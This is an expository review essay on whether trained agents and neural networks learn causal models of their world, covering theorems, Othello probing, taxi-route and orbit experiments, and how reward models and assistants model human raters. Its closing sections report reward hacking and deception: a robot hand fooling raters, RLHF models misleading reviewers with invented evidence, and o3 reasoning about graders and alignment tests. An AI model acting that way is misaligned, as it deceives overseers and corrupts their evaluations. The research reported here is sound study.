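The proof works by finding the point at which the best decision switches. Suppose a program decides whether to accept a repair or send it back, without seeing the repair. As before, Y = 1 means that the repair works and X = 1 means that it looks right. Accepting earns 1 if the repair works and 0 if it doesn't. Sending it back earns 0.4 either way. The decision doesn't affect the repair, so the first assumption holds.

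We know these payoffs and want to find p = P(Y=1 | do(X=1)), the chance that a repair works after someone has made it look right. With the earlier probabilities, p is 0.5 if working causes a repair to look right and 0.8 if looking right somehow causes it to work.

Telling the program that someone has made the repair look right isn't enough. Accepting then earns p on average, which beats 0.4 in both cases, so the program accepts and we learn little. Instead we tell it about a mixture. With probability q, someone takes a random repair and makes it look right. Otherwise, they substitute a broken repair that looks right, which is do(X=1, Y=0). Accepting now earns q · p on average, so the best decision switches where q · p = 0.4:

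q_crit = 0.4 / p

If p is 0.5, an optimal program starts accepting when q reaches 0.8. If p is 0.8, it starts when q reaches 0.5. We can therefore find p by raising q step by step until the program starts accepting, calling that value q_crit, and calculating p = 0.4 / q_crit.

Repeating the procedure with do(X=0) gives the chance that a repair works after someone has made it look wrong. If this is also 0.5, the repair's appearance has no effect on whether it works. If the payoff also depended on appearance, we could set Y instead and find out whether working affects appearance. In the proof for larger graphs, we start with the direct causes of the utility and work back along the arrows, using the probabilities we have already found to calculate the next ones.

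If the program is allowed a regret of up to 0.02, it may choose wrongly whenever the two options are within 0.02 of each other. If p is 0.5, it might then switch anywhere between q = 0.76 and q = 0.84, so our estimate of p would fall between about 0.48 and 0.53. That range still rules out p = 0.8, but we could no longer tell whether making a repair look right raises its chance of working from 0.50 to 0.52, which is how weak arrows go missing in Theorem 2.

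The theorems show that an observer who knows the payoffs could reconstruct the causal model from an agent's decisions, whatever the agent's design and training. They don't establish where the agent stores this information, or whether the agent contains anything we would recognize as a causal graph.

The theorems also don't guarantee that training will produce such an agent. If the training data don't show which way the causal arrows point, as with the weather records, no training method can reliably produce an agent that copes with every intervention. Even unlabeled examples from a changed setting can help, though. If someone makes more repairs work and more repairs then look right, the arrow must run from working to looking right. The theorems are therefore compatible with the worry about causal confusion, since they imply that a very confused system will do badly after some interventions.

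### Agents that pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent whose actions do change the environment. The environment is always in one of a finite number of states, and P_ss'(a) is the probability that action a moves it from state s to state s'. The agent sees the state exactly and can reach any state from any other, and these probabilities stay the same over time.

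The agent must achieve a given goal. A simple goal is to reach a certain state, either at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine simple ones in sequence or as alternatives. The paper's example is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a sequence of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable.

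For any such agent and any n greater than 1, its choices determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and the agent achieves goals of depth 101 at only half the best possible success rate (δ = 0.5), the error is at most 0.1. Even a rather unreliable agent must therefore have learned a lot about its environment if it can pursue goals this long. The limit is much less informative for rare events, since an error of 0.01 is large compared with a probability of 0.001.

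The proof again uses the point at which the agent's choice switches. Suppose restarting a server succeeds with some unknown probability. We ask the agent either to press the left button and then have at most k successes in 100 restarts, or to press the right button and then have more than k. The button it presses shows which outcome it treats as more likely. If it switches from right to left as k increases past about 70, the probability of a successful restart is about 0.7.

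Richens and colleagues tested this method in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to these agents. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Short-sighted agents are exempt from this requirement. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals about the next step, its choices can't be used to bound any transition probability. Such an agent may need to know which action is more likely to reach the goal, but not how likely each action is to reach it.

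Transition probabilities are also less than a full causal model. If each state records whether a repair works and whether it looks right, the transition probabilities give the chance of each combination after each action, such as rewriting the code or polishing the explanation. An agent can plan with those actions using only these probabilities. But almost any set of them is consistent with both "it looks right because it works" and "it works because it looks right". The agent would need to know which is true to predict the effect of an intervention outside its usual actions, such as someone changing the reviewer's screen. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

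### Weaker demands on the agent

Real systems often act partly at random, and they do better on some tasks than others. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) therefore allows random choices and limits only the agent's average regret over a set of test goals. Suppose one button leads to success 75% of the time and the other 25%. An agent that presses the wrong button with probability w succeeds 0.75 − 0.5w of the time, which falls short of the best possible success rate by a fraction 2w/3. If the shortfall is at most 10%, the agent presses the wrong button at most 15% of the time. When one button is clearly better, an agent with low regret therefore rarely chooses wrong, and we can still estimate the transition probabilities from its choices. When the buttons are nearly equal, wrong choices add little regret, so we learn less from what the agent chooses.

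If choosing an action counts as an intervention, these probabilities are causal in a limited sense, because they predict what happens when the agent acts. Nayebi shows that they generally aren't enough to answer what-if questions about a particular past case, such as whether a failed repair would have succeeded if the assistant had written it differently. We would also need to know how chance events would have carried over from one version to the other. The probabilities also don't determine which variables in the same state cause which others.

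*General agents contain world models* left open the case of agents that see only part of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to these agents. But if every state looks the same to an agent, its best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover them from its behavior. Nayebi proves a more modest requirement, that an agent with low regret must keep two histories apart in its memory if they lead to clearly different odds on the tests it faces. It can forget distinctions that no test depends on without increasing its regret.

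Most of these results assume an agent that can do many different things well. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, instead consider an agent that is optimal for only one reward function. They find that with n states and m actions, the optimal policy contains exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, whereas a complete description of the environment would need 1,900 separate probabilities.

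The proof by Harwood and colleagues uses a symmetry. A policy picks one of m actions in each of n states, so there are mⁿ possible policies. Swapping the labels of the actions turns an environment where one policy is best into an environment where another is best. If every environment was equally likely to begin with, each policy is therefore best in an equal share of them. Learning which policy is best narrows the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ, which amounts to n log₂ m bits of information. The result also holds under other starting assumptions that treat the actions alike. Harwood and colleagues call this a partial world model. The policy identifies the best action in each state but can leave much of the rest of the environment unknown.

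### A claimed conflict between prediction and causality

*The Predictive-Causal Gap* (Kejun Liu, May 2026) argues that training for prediction can lead a network away from causal structure, and that larger networks won't fix this. This looks like the opposite of Richens and Everitt's conclusion.

Liu divides the world into a "system", s, which the modeler cares about, and an "environment", e, which is everything else. An encoder compresses the two into a single number and is trained to make that number's next value as easy as possible to predict from its current one. Liu measures "causal fidelity", the share of the encoder's sensitivity that is to s. It ranges from 0, when the encoder responds only to e, to 1, when it responds only to s.

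Across 2,695 training runs with small neural networks, mean fidelity was 0.49, and only 2.5% of runs scored above 0.70. In a version with 100 environment variables and linear encoders, fidelity fell almost to zero, while prediction error was 92% lower than for an encoder that used only s.

Liu also constructs an example by hand:

s at the next step = 0.05s − 0.90e + noise

e at the next step = 0.98e + noise

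An encoder that outputs only s has a squared prediction error of 0.174, and one that outputs only e has an error of 0.100. The best linear mixture of the two has an error of 0.074, so training for prediction favors a mixture over s alone. This still holds if the numbers change slightly.

But "causal" has an unusual meaning here. In these equations, e strongly affects s and s has no effect on e, so predicting s after an intervention requires keeping track of e. An encoder that ignored e would leave out the main cause of s, in Richens and Everitt's sense of the word. Liu's own calculations support this, since the best encoder for predicting the next value of s reports almost nothing but e, and its error is less than a third of the error from using s alone. Fidelity therefore measures how closely an encoder tracks the part of the world that the modeler chose, which may or may not contain the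 causes.

The results also do not show that prediction favors the environment as strongly as Liu claims. A mean of 0.49 corresponds to nearly equal sensitivity to s and e. According to the paper's theorem, the best encoder weights e more heavily than s, but in the constructed example the weights are 0.72 on s and 0.69 on e.

The low error in the example also comes mainly from an output that hardly varies, rather than from successful prediction. Because s and e tend to have opposite signs, they nearly cancel in the best mixture. From Liu's figures, the mixture's variance is about 0.074, the same as its prediction error, so its current value is almost no help in predicting its next one. If an encoder outputs only s, however, its current value can predict over 90% of the variance in its next one. This kind of training rewards small outputs as well as predictable ones. The neural networks had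 errors 99.3% lower than the best linear encoder, but a network can lower this error simply by shrinking its output, and Liu's account of the training mentions nothing to prevent that.

In a further experiment with a nonlinear system, networks trained to predict both s and e tracked e more closely than s in 55% of cases, compared with 24% for networks trained to predict s alone. Liu's supplement calls this signal "weak" because the difference in tracking was usually tiny. Networks trained to predict both tracked e more closely by more than 5% in only one of 51 cases, and those trained to predict s alone did so in none of 49.

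Liu puts more weight on a test in which the environment changed after training. The median error of the networks that predicted both variables rose by a factor of 1.82, while the error of those that predicted only s stayed the same. However, the change doubled the random noise in e. Before the change, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3 in s and 0.2 in e, so the doubling raised the total variance from 0.13 to 0.25. If the error counts both variables, as the setup suggests, the error of even a perfect one-step predictor would rise by a factor of about 1.92. The test therefore doesn't show that the networks had learned the wrong thing.

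A system with limited capacity still keeps the information that helps with its training objective, whether or not its designers care about that information. For example, if raters' habits are easier to predict than software bugs, a small reward model might devote more of its capacity to the habits.

### Applying the theorems to ratings

None of these papers analyzes human raters, so applying them to RLHF is an inference. Richens and Everitt's theorems fit the reward model best. Its decision is a prediction of the rater's verdict, and its utility is how close that prediction is to the actual verdict. The prediction is made after the verdict and can't change it, so the theorems' first assumption holds. The variables that affect the utility include the rater's verdict, the rater's beliefs, what appeared on the screen, and whether the repair works. A reward model that stayed accurate after every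 intervention on these variables would therefore have to contain a causal model of the rating process, including its errors.

That is far more than RLHF normally requires of a reward model. The interventions would include giving raters a screen that makes the warning impossible to miss, having them test other dates, and changing the guidelines to stop penalizing long answers. The reward model would also need information about each change, but its only inputs are a prompt and an answer. If the raters it learns from all follow the same procedure, it can predict their ratings well from correlations that would fail under a different one.

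The coding assistant breaks the first assumption because its decision is the repair, which affects what the rater sees and believes, and therefore the score. Richens and Everitt expect their theorems to extend to such cases, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs, but they haven't proved this. The theorem about agents with many goals does allow actions to change the environment. If we apply it to an assistant that works with reviewers over many steps, it supports the narrower conclusion that the assistant's behavior must reflect how likely approval is after each of its actions.

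This narrower knowledge could be enough to cause problems. An assistant might learn that polishing the explanation raises the chance of approval from 50% to 80%, without learning whether that happens because reviewers understand the code better or because they stop reading it. Since the reviewers' beliefs are hidden from the assistant, Nayebi's result requires it to distinguish between those beliefs only as far as they affect the outcomes it has to predict. The exemption for short-sighted agents may also apply to an assistant that writes a single answer for a single score, since it would only need to know which answer is likely to score best.

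The second assumption can fail too. Suppose a working repair with a clear explanation gets the top score from every kind of rater, under every set of guidelines. Then the assistant can always write that kind of repair and get the top score without any model of its raters. The theorems require such a model only if the best-scoring repair depends on who is rating it and how, as it would if hurried reviewers preferred a convincing fake and careful ones rejected it.

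Training could unintentionally create these conditions. An assistant might face hidden tests on one task, a human reviewer on another, and a reward model with its own guidelines on a third, with instructions that describe the grader each time. Robustness to every possible change is an extreme requirement, but Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes would still reveal some causal knowledge. The more graders the assistant can satisfy from a description alone, the more it must have learned about how each one assigns scores.

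## How much causal structure do trained networks learn?

The theorems do not show what training produces in practice. To find out, researchers often train networks on small artificial worlds, such as board games, where the researchers know every fact and rule.

### A board game without a board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colors of many discs, and the colors keep changing.

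Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. The network saw only lists of squares, such as C5 or D6, and had to predict the next one. Nobody gave it the rules or any sign that there was a board. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorization can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that began with one particular move, out of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02% on test games.

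*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, compares the network to a crow that sits outside a window, hears two people play, and starts calling out legal moves. We would suspect that the crow was keeping track of the board. To test whether the network was doing so, Li and colleagues used probes. A probe is a small, separate classifier that learns to predict some fact from a network's activations, in this case whether a square is empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, while the same kind of probe misclassified 26% when applied to an untrained network.

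A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. A probe got three-quarters of the squares right even on the untrained network, which almost never predicted a legal move. A powerful probe may also be computing the board position by itself from traces of the moves.

To test whether the network's internal board causally affects its predictions, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe decoded a board with one disc flipped, then let the network finish its prediction. If the network relies on this internal board, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the edited board. Compared with those moves, its predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out. Editing worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce,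 where average errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

Similarly, we might find with a probe that the coding assistant's activations encode whether a rater will notice a warning. To learn whether this information affects the assistant's repairs, we would have to edit those activations and see whether the repair changes.

Li and colleagues used nonlinear probes because linear ones misclassified more than 20% of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. With those labels, a linear probe got up to 99.6% of squares right, and adding a single vector to the activations at each layer flipped a disc in the network's representation of the board. So a probe can fail because the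 researcher has described the world in the wrong terms, even when the network represents that world well.

Nanda and colleagues also found that the internal board explains only part of what the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network often computes the legal moves before the layer where the complete board appears. Late in a game, most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves, so a rougher rule may be enough. Yet editing the internal board changed the network's late-game predictions in the right way, which suggests that it uses several methods at once.

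Later work has repeated the basic finding at both ends of the size range. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. All of them learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy on a test that used no labeled examples. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the board also appears in a transformer with one layer and a single attention head, although deeper networks represent it more strongly. (A transformer is the type of network behind most language models.)

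These networks have learned how each move changes the board, which is a simple kind of causal knowledge. The data made this unusually easy to learn because the moves were random. Each move worked like a small experiment, since no player's strategy linked it to what came later.

### Beliefs about hidden states

The moves in Othello determine the board exactly. In many other situations, the past leaves several possibilities open, and the best predictor keeps a probability for each one. Researchers call this set of probabilities a belief state.

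Suppose a reviewer is either hurried and approves 90% of repairs, or careful and approves 60%. If both are equally likely at first, one approval raises the probability that the reviewer is hurried to 0.45 / 0.75, or 60%. A second approval raises it to 0.54 / 0.78, or about 69%. Each step applies Bayes' rule, with the previous belief as the prior. If the hidden state can change between observations, the predictor has to account for that before the next update.

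*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) tests whether a network trained only to predict the next symbol keeps track of beliefs about the hidden states of the process generating the symbols. One test process has three hidden states, so each belief can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. The beliefs that can arise form a fractal. A linear projection of the trained network's activations closely matched this fractal.

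The match is striking because the network had no direct access to the hidden states, just as a reward model has no direct access to a reviewer's mood. But this result comes from decoding, which is weaker evidence than the Othello edits that the network uses what it represents. Beliefs about a hidden state are also less than a full causal model. A system could infer from a run of approvals that a reviewer is probably hurried without representing what would make the reviewer slow down.

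### Good directions from a bad map

Predicting legal moves can be a very weak test. In a version of Connect-4 with seven columns of 1,000 rows each, where players drop discs until the grid is full, a move would be illegal only if its column was already full. A program that ignored the board and picked a column at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

The example comes from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which also reports a more realistic experiment with taxi rides in Manhattan. The researchers took the start and end points of real rides, generated turn-by-turn directions between them on a map of 4,580 intersections, and trained transformers to predict the next turn. A network trained on shortest routes seemed to have learned the map. It found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips, nearly all its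 next turns were legal, and a probe could read the taxi's current intersection from its activations 91% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network allowed exactly the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, as it should when the taxis have the same destination. The network scored only 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. When two routes led to different situations, it identified only 20% of the continuations that were possible from one but not the other.

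They also tried to reconstruct the city's street map from the directions given by another network, which was trained on random walks through the city. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional random errors don't explain this, because directions from the true map, with random errors added at the same rate, produced a much more accurate map.

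The faults mattered when the taxi had to take a detour. Vafa and colleagues replaced the network's choice at random turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, the shortest-route network's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. With a 10% chance, it fell to 6%. A detour is an intervention that moves the taxi somewhere unexpected, and a driver with a good map would plan a new route from there.

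### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems, and it predicted planetary positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

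Next they trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet. Its predictions were poor, though the task should have been easy if the network already represented the positions and masses in a useful form. They then used a program that searches for formulas to summarize the predictions in five different samples. It found a different formula for each sample, and all five were nonsensical. In one of them, the force depended on a mass but not on distance. When a simple method was given the true positions, velocities and masses, the same procedure recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the test could be passed.

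The poor force predictions are good evidence that the network hadn't learned gravity in a form it could reuse, but they don't show that it had learned five laws of its own. Vafa and colleagues read too much into the five formulas when they conclude that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. All five samples came from the same further-trained network, and a formula search always returns something. If the predictions are bad enough that no short formula fits them well, small differences between samples could easily change which formula the search picks.

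In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace much of the failure to how the network received its data. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token. Before training, the tokens for neighboring bins are no more alike than any other two, so the network has to learn which positions are close together. It learned this imperfectly, and its token representations turned a circular orbit into a fuzzy cloud. This makes it hard to calculate distances, let alone a force that depends on them.

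In a simpler setting, a one-dimensional wave, Liu and colleagues measured how this problem depends on the number of bins V and the amount of training data D. The error in the network's internal map was roughly proportional to V^1.33 / D^1.15. Halving the number of bins therefore cut the error by a factor of about 2.5, while doubling the data cut it by a factor of about 2.2.

They also replaced the tokens with ordinary continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training, so that the network would learn to recover from its own small errors. The network then learned to fit ellipses, like Kepler. To get from ellipses to forces, they had to limit how far back the network could look. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

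r(next) ≈ 2r(now) − r(previous) + a · Δt²

where a is the acceleration that gravity causes. Two recent positions and the acceleration are enough. A network that sees a long stretch of the orbit can predict well by continuing the curve, but one that sees only the last few positions has much more reason to work out the acceleration. With the short view, the network's internal representations did contain Newtonian forces.

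The two solutions would respond differently to an intervention. If a passing object knocked the planet off course, a network that fits one curve to the whole past would at first predict wrongly, because it would still be fitting positions from the old orbit. A network that calculates forces would predict correctly again once the recent positions it uses all came after the disturbance. Both predict undisturbed orbits well, so we can't tell from accuracy on those orbits which solution training has produced. The orbits in this study were also simpler than the original ones, since every planet circled a fixed sun of the same mass.

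### Enough of the board

In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues also used Othello. They took networks that had learned to predict moves and trained them further to report the whole board. The reported boards often had errors, but the legal moves on a wrong board frequently matched those on the true one. The networks seem to have kept enough of the board to find the next move. In another test, the networks tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same moves.

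The networks had still learned much that they could reuse. When Vafa and colleagues trained a previously untrained transformer to judge which color had more discs on the board, it was right 75% of the time. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves was right 96% of the time after the same training, even though predicting moves does not require counting discs. A network can therefore have a useful but uneven model of its world, with more detail where the training task required it.

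Likewise, a reward model doesn't have to distinguish a tired rater from an impatient one if both approve the same repairs, even though a longer break would help only the tired rater.

### Learning how to experiment

The experiments so far test for causal knowledge of one particular world. A system might instead learn how to investigate new ones. Lange and Kording point out that an agent that can act often doesn't need to infer causes from passive records, because it can change something and watch what happens.

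Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models*, asked whether a system can learn to experiment just by watching. They trained agents to imitate records of an expert who first changed variables to see what each one affected, then used the results to reach a goal. The agents took no actions of their own during training, but when they were later able to act, they experimented in the same way, and they found and used causal links that had never appeared in their training data. Language models could also apply the strategy to new cases after reading a few examples in a prompt, as long as the examples included explanations and reasoning.

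A network still can't learn from passive records which way causation runs in a world where nobody has experimented. But it can learn from them how to experiment, and internet text contains many accounts of people testing what an editor, an examiner or a search engine responds to. An assistant that could submit several versions of a repair and see the verdict on each might use the same method to find out what its reviewers respond to.

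### Connecting scattered facts

An assistant in ordinary training rarely gets to run such a test. To learn that its raters seldom scroll down, for example, it would have to combine evidence from thousands of scores, because no single score contains that fact. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) studied a text version of this problem in *Connecting the Dots*.

In one experiment, researchers further trained a language model on documents that gave only the distances between known cities and an unknown city with a code name. Distances from three known cities are usually enough to locate the unknown one, but no single document contained the answer. When later asked which city it was, the model could identify it as Paris and use this to answer further questions about the city, without being given the distances again or writing out any reasoning. In other experiments, models trained only on individual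 coin flips could report that the coin was biased, and models trained only on pairs of inputs and outputs could define the function that connected them.

Treutlein and colleagues call this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning, because the model draws a conclusion from training examples that are not in its prompt. They found it unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn complicated structures. In the city experiment, the model also already knew a great deal about Paris and only had to connect a new name to it, an advantage that many discoveries lack.

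A model trained on ratings may have the same advantage. Pretraining text includes many descriptions of hurried and gullible reviewers, so the model might only have to connect those descriptions to whoever is scoring it. But the city model learned by predicting text that contained the evidence. A reward model also learns by prediction, so it is a fairly close parallel. The assistant, however, usually can't read its scores, and the experiment doesn't show whether it could infer its raters' habits from how those scores change its behavior.

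### Are language models causal parrots?

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević et al., 2023) argues that much of what language models appear to know about causes could come straight from text. Books and websites state that altitude lowers temperature and that smoking causes cancer. A model that learns which causal statements tend to go together can answer many causal questions correctly, even if it has no causal model of mountains or lungs. It would be repeating other people's findings, and its correct answers would show little about whether it could handle a new case.

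The objection can be tested in situations that the training text doesn't cover. The Othello network had no text about boards to repeat, so it rules out the broadest version of the objection, that prediction can never produce more than surface patterns. The city experiment is even harder to dismiss as parroting, because nobody had ever written down which city the code name stood for.

The planets provide some evidence on the other side. Vafa and colleagues gave three leading models of mid-2025 (OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 times, along with the strength of the force on it at ten of those times, labelled only "outcome". In the example they print, the first known outcome is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ at the coordinates (−26.06, −7.01), and the second is 2.909 × 10⁻⁵ at (−26.04, −7.08). Multiplying each by the squared distance from the sun gives 0.0212 both times,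 as Newton's law requires. Anyone who thinks of trying the law can then find the other outcomes by dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the outcome should be about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

Most of the models' answers were poor, although all three could surely recite Newton's law. We would expect this from a system that has learned the law's wording but doesn't recognize when the law applies. However, the test was small, with five solar systems, and asking for 450 numbers in one answer may have caused some of the errors. The models are also well over a year old.

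In an older test, from 2024, Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap when they gave language models logic puzzles with clues about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. It scored only 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. Today's models might be much more consistent, but a perfect score on the puzzles alone wouldn't prove it.

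### Video played backward

Video models learn from footage, which shows causes at work without describing them. *YoCausal* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 openly available models on 1,232 real clips, each played forward and backward. These models generate video by removing noise, and a higher error at this task indicates that the model assigns the clip a lower probability. A model that understands the clip should assign a lower probability to the backward version.

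The best model preferred the forward version 58.9% of the time. People identified the right direction in 79.1% of cases, with an "unknown" answer counting as half right. But a model could learn that smoke never flows back into a chimney without learning what causes what. Xie and colleagues therefore compared clips with a visible cause and effect, such as a hammer breaking a vase, with clips that had none, such as a car cruising along a highway. A system that understands causes should find it more surprising when the first kind is reversed. The difference between the two kinds was 8.7 percentage points for people and 5.9 for the best model on this measure. The model best at telling forward from backward showed no such difference.

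People scored 85% on the causal clips and had little room to improve, while the model with the 5.9-point difference scored 55% on those and 49% on the others, close to guessing. The results therefore don't show that the models have two-thirds of a person's causal understanding. On 500 everyday clips, 11 of the 13 models preferred the forward version only 26% to 38% of the time. Chance can't explain results so far below 50%, so something about backward clips must make their noise easier for these models to remove. Comparing causal clips with the others cancels this bias only if it affects both kinds equally.

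Larger and newer models tended to rank higher. The study leaves out closed commercial systems because its method requires access to a model's weights. It also tests a looser idea of causality than one based on the effects of interventions.

### Agents with a causal model supplied

Giving language-model agents a causal model of their task shouldn't help much if they already have a good one. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027) describes a system that builds such a model from an agent's records. In an online shop, for example, the system looks for changes in shipping that repeatedly follow a change to a payment. It then uses these links to check the agent's proposed actions and predict their effects.

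On 134 simulated household tasks, agents with this system succeeded 49.6% of the time, compared with 37.3% for agents that instead predicted from past sequences of events and 41.8% for agents with no world model. On customer-service tasks for a shop, the figures were 54.9%, 33.3% and 38.1%.

Supplying the correct causal graph without the rest of the system helped less on the household tasks, where agents succeeded only 42.5% of the time. In a separate shop test, agents with the correct graph succeeded 45% of the time, rising to 75% when the prompt also highlighted their current goal. The graph was the same in both cases, so the agents had been failing to use information they already had. Decoding and editing in the Othello work test the same difference between having information and using it, but here the unused information was in the prompt.

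Song and Cai advise treating most of the agent results as diagnostic comparisons, not precise rankings. Most of the shop percentages for the simpler methods are exact multiples of 1/21, which suggests that some of them are based on as few as 21 tasks. The results make it plausible that current agents have incomplete causal models or fail to apply them, but they don't show how large the problem is.

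### Which training data produce a coherent model?

The networks in these experiments were best at tracking the current state of their surroundings and the effects of actions that appeared often in training. They were much less reliable at treating equivalent situations alike or applying a general law to a new task. Their performance depended heavily on the variety of their training data.

The taxi networks provide the clearest comparison. The network trained on random walks scored 0.50 on a test of whether it treated the same place as the same place, while the one trained on shortest routes scored 0.10. The random-walk network also identified essentially all the continuations that distinguish two places, and it coped far better with detours. It was larger and had more training data, but size alone can't explain the difference. A third network, as large as the random-walk one, was trained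 on slightly varied shortest routes, with more than ten times as much data as the smaller shortest-route network. It scored only 0.05 on the same test, and its routes broke down after detours just as quickly as the smaller network's.

Othello shows the same pattern. On the stricter tests by Vafa and colleagues, a network trained on random games did well, while one trained on championship games usually failed to recognize when two openings led to the same board. The championship network also failed immediately when someone forced an unexpected move. This comparison is less controlled, because the networks also differed in how much data they were trained on, with about 140,000 championship games and 20 million random ones. But experts, like efficient taxi drivers, visit only a small part of what is possible, and within that part a network can predict well from patterns that fail elsewhere.

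Human rating data probably resembles the shortest routes more than the random walks. Most repairs that raters see come from an assistant that already writes fairly good ones, so working code, a clean screen and a sensible explanation tend to appear together. A reward model trained on such repairs might give the wrong score to one with an unusual combination of those features. This failure would differ from the one Wentworth describes, in which the system understands its raters well and exploits their mistakes.

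Pretraining offers much more variety. It includes reviews by careless and careful people, complaints about both, and explanations of why bad work passed review. If a language model has a coherent causal model of its raters, it probably learned most of that model during pretraining, before it received any scores.

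## What do language models infer from the feedback they receive?

A language model could learn a great deal about hurried reviewers from its pretraining text without ever connecting that knowledge to its own scores. If the model exploits a reviewer's mistake, that doesn't show it has made the connection, because it could have found the same exploit by trial and error.

### Exploits found by trial and error

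In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots on human judgments. People watched pairs of short clips and picked the one closer to the desired behavior. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to move between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp on a flat screen. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth.

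The network behind the hand had never read anything about people or cameras, and it didn't need to. Suppose the hand hovers in front of the camera with probability p and otherwise tries a real grasp. To use made-up numbers, hovering wins approval 60% of the time, and grasping, which is hard for a beginner, 10%. If an adjustable number θ sets p through p = σ(θ), each training step moves θ in proportion to

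p(1 − p)(0.6 − 0.1)

At p = 0.5 this is 0.125, so hovering becomes more common. The raters' mistake affects the step only through the number 0.6, so the step would be the same if a broken sensor had produced that number or if people had wanted the hand to hover.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found a similar effect in text and code. People had a few minutes to judge answers to questions about a long passage, or solutions to programming problems. After ordinary RLHF, they approved more of the model's answers, but the answers were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task. The model had become better at defending wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the simple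 tests people tried.

Nobody had asked the model to mislead anyone. Unlike the hand, it had been trained on plenty of text about people and might have used that knowledge. But trial and error could have produced the same results without it.

We could distinguish a habit from a model of the rater by changing the rater and telling the assistant about the change. Suppose we tell the coding assistant in its prompt that the next reviewer ignores explanations and only runs the code. An assistant with a habit of polishing explanations would keep polishing them, while one that had worked out why polished explanations earned high ratings could stop without any new training.

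### Reasoning about a grader

Researchers can search a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) for signs that it is reasoning about its grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) did this for OpenAI's o3 in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. They define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight "outside of the narrative of the scenario". For example, a model is metagaming if it is asked to fix a bug and starts reasoning about hidden tests. This counts even if the model doesn't decide whether it is in training, in a test or in real use, and even if its guess about the grader is wrong.

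The study compared versions of o3 saved during a period of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. An automated monitor read the model's reasoning on scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave and on hard engineering problems. Metagaming became more common on both. A narrower measure, how often the model remarked that it seemed to be in an alignment test, rose from 2% to 20.6% on the tempting scenarios and stayed at zero on the engineering problems. The training included no alignment scenarios.

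In a scenario where the model could falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. Words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" also came to refer more often to something outside the task that checks or scores it. One version wrote that "maybe the dataset's scoring uses LLM to evaluate believability". The model also searched its environment more often for a grader it assumed was there.

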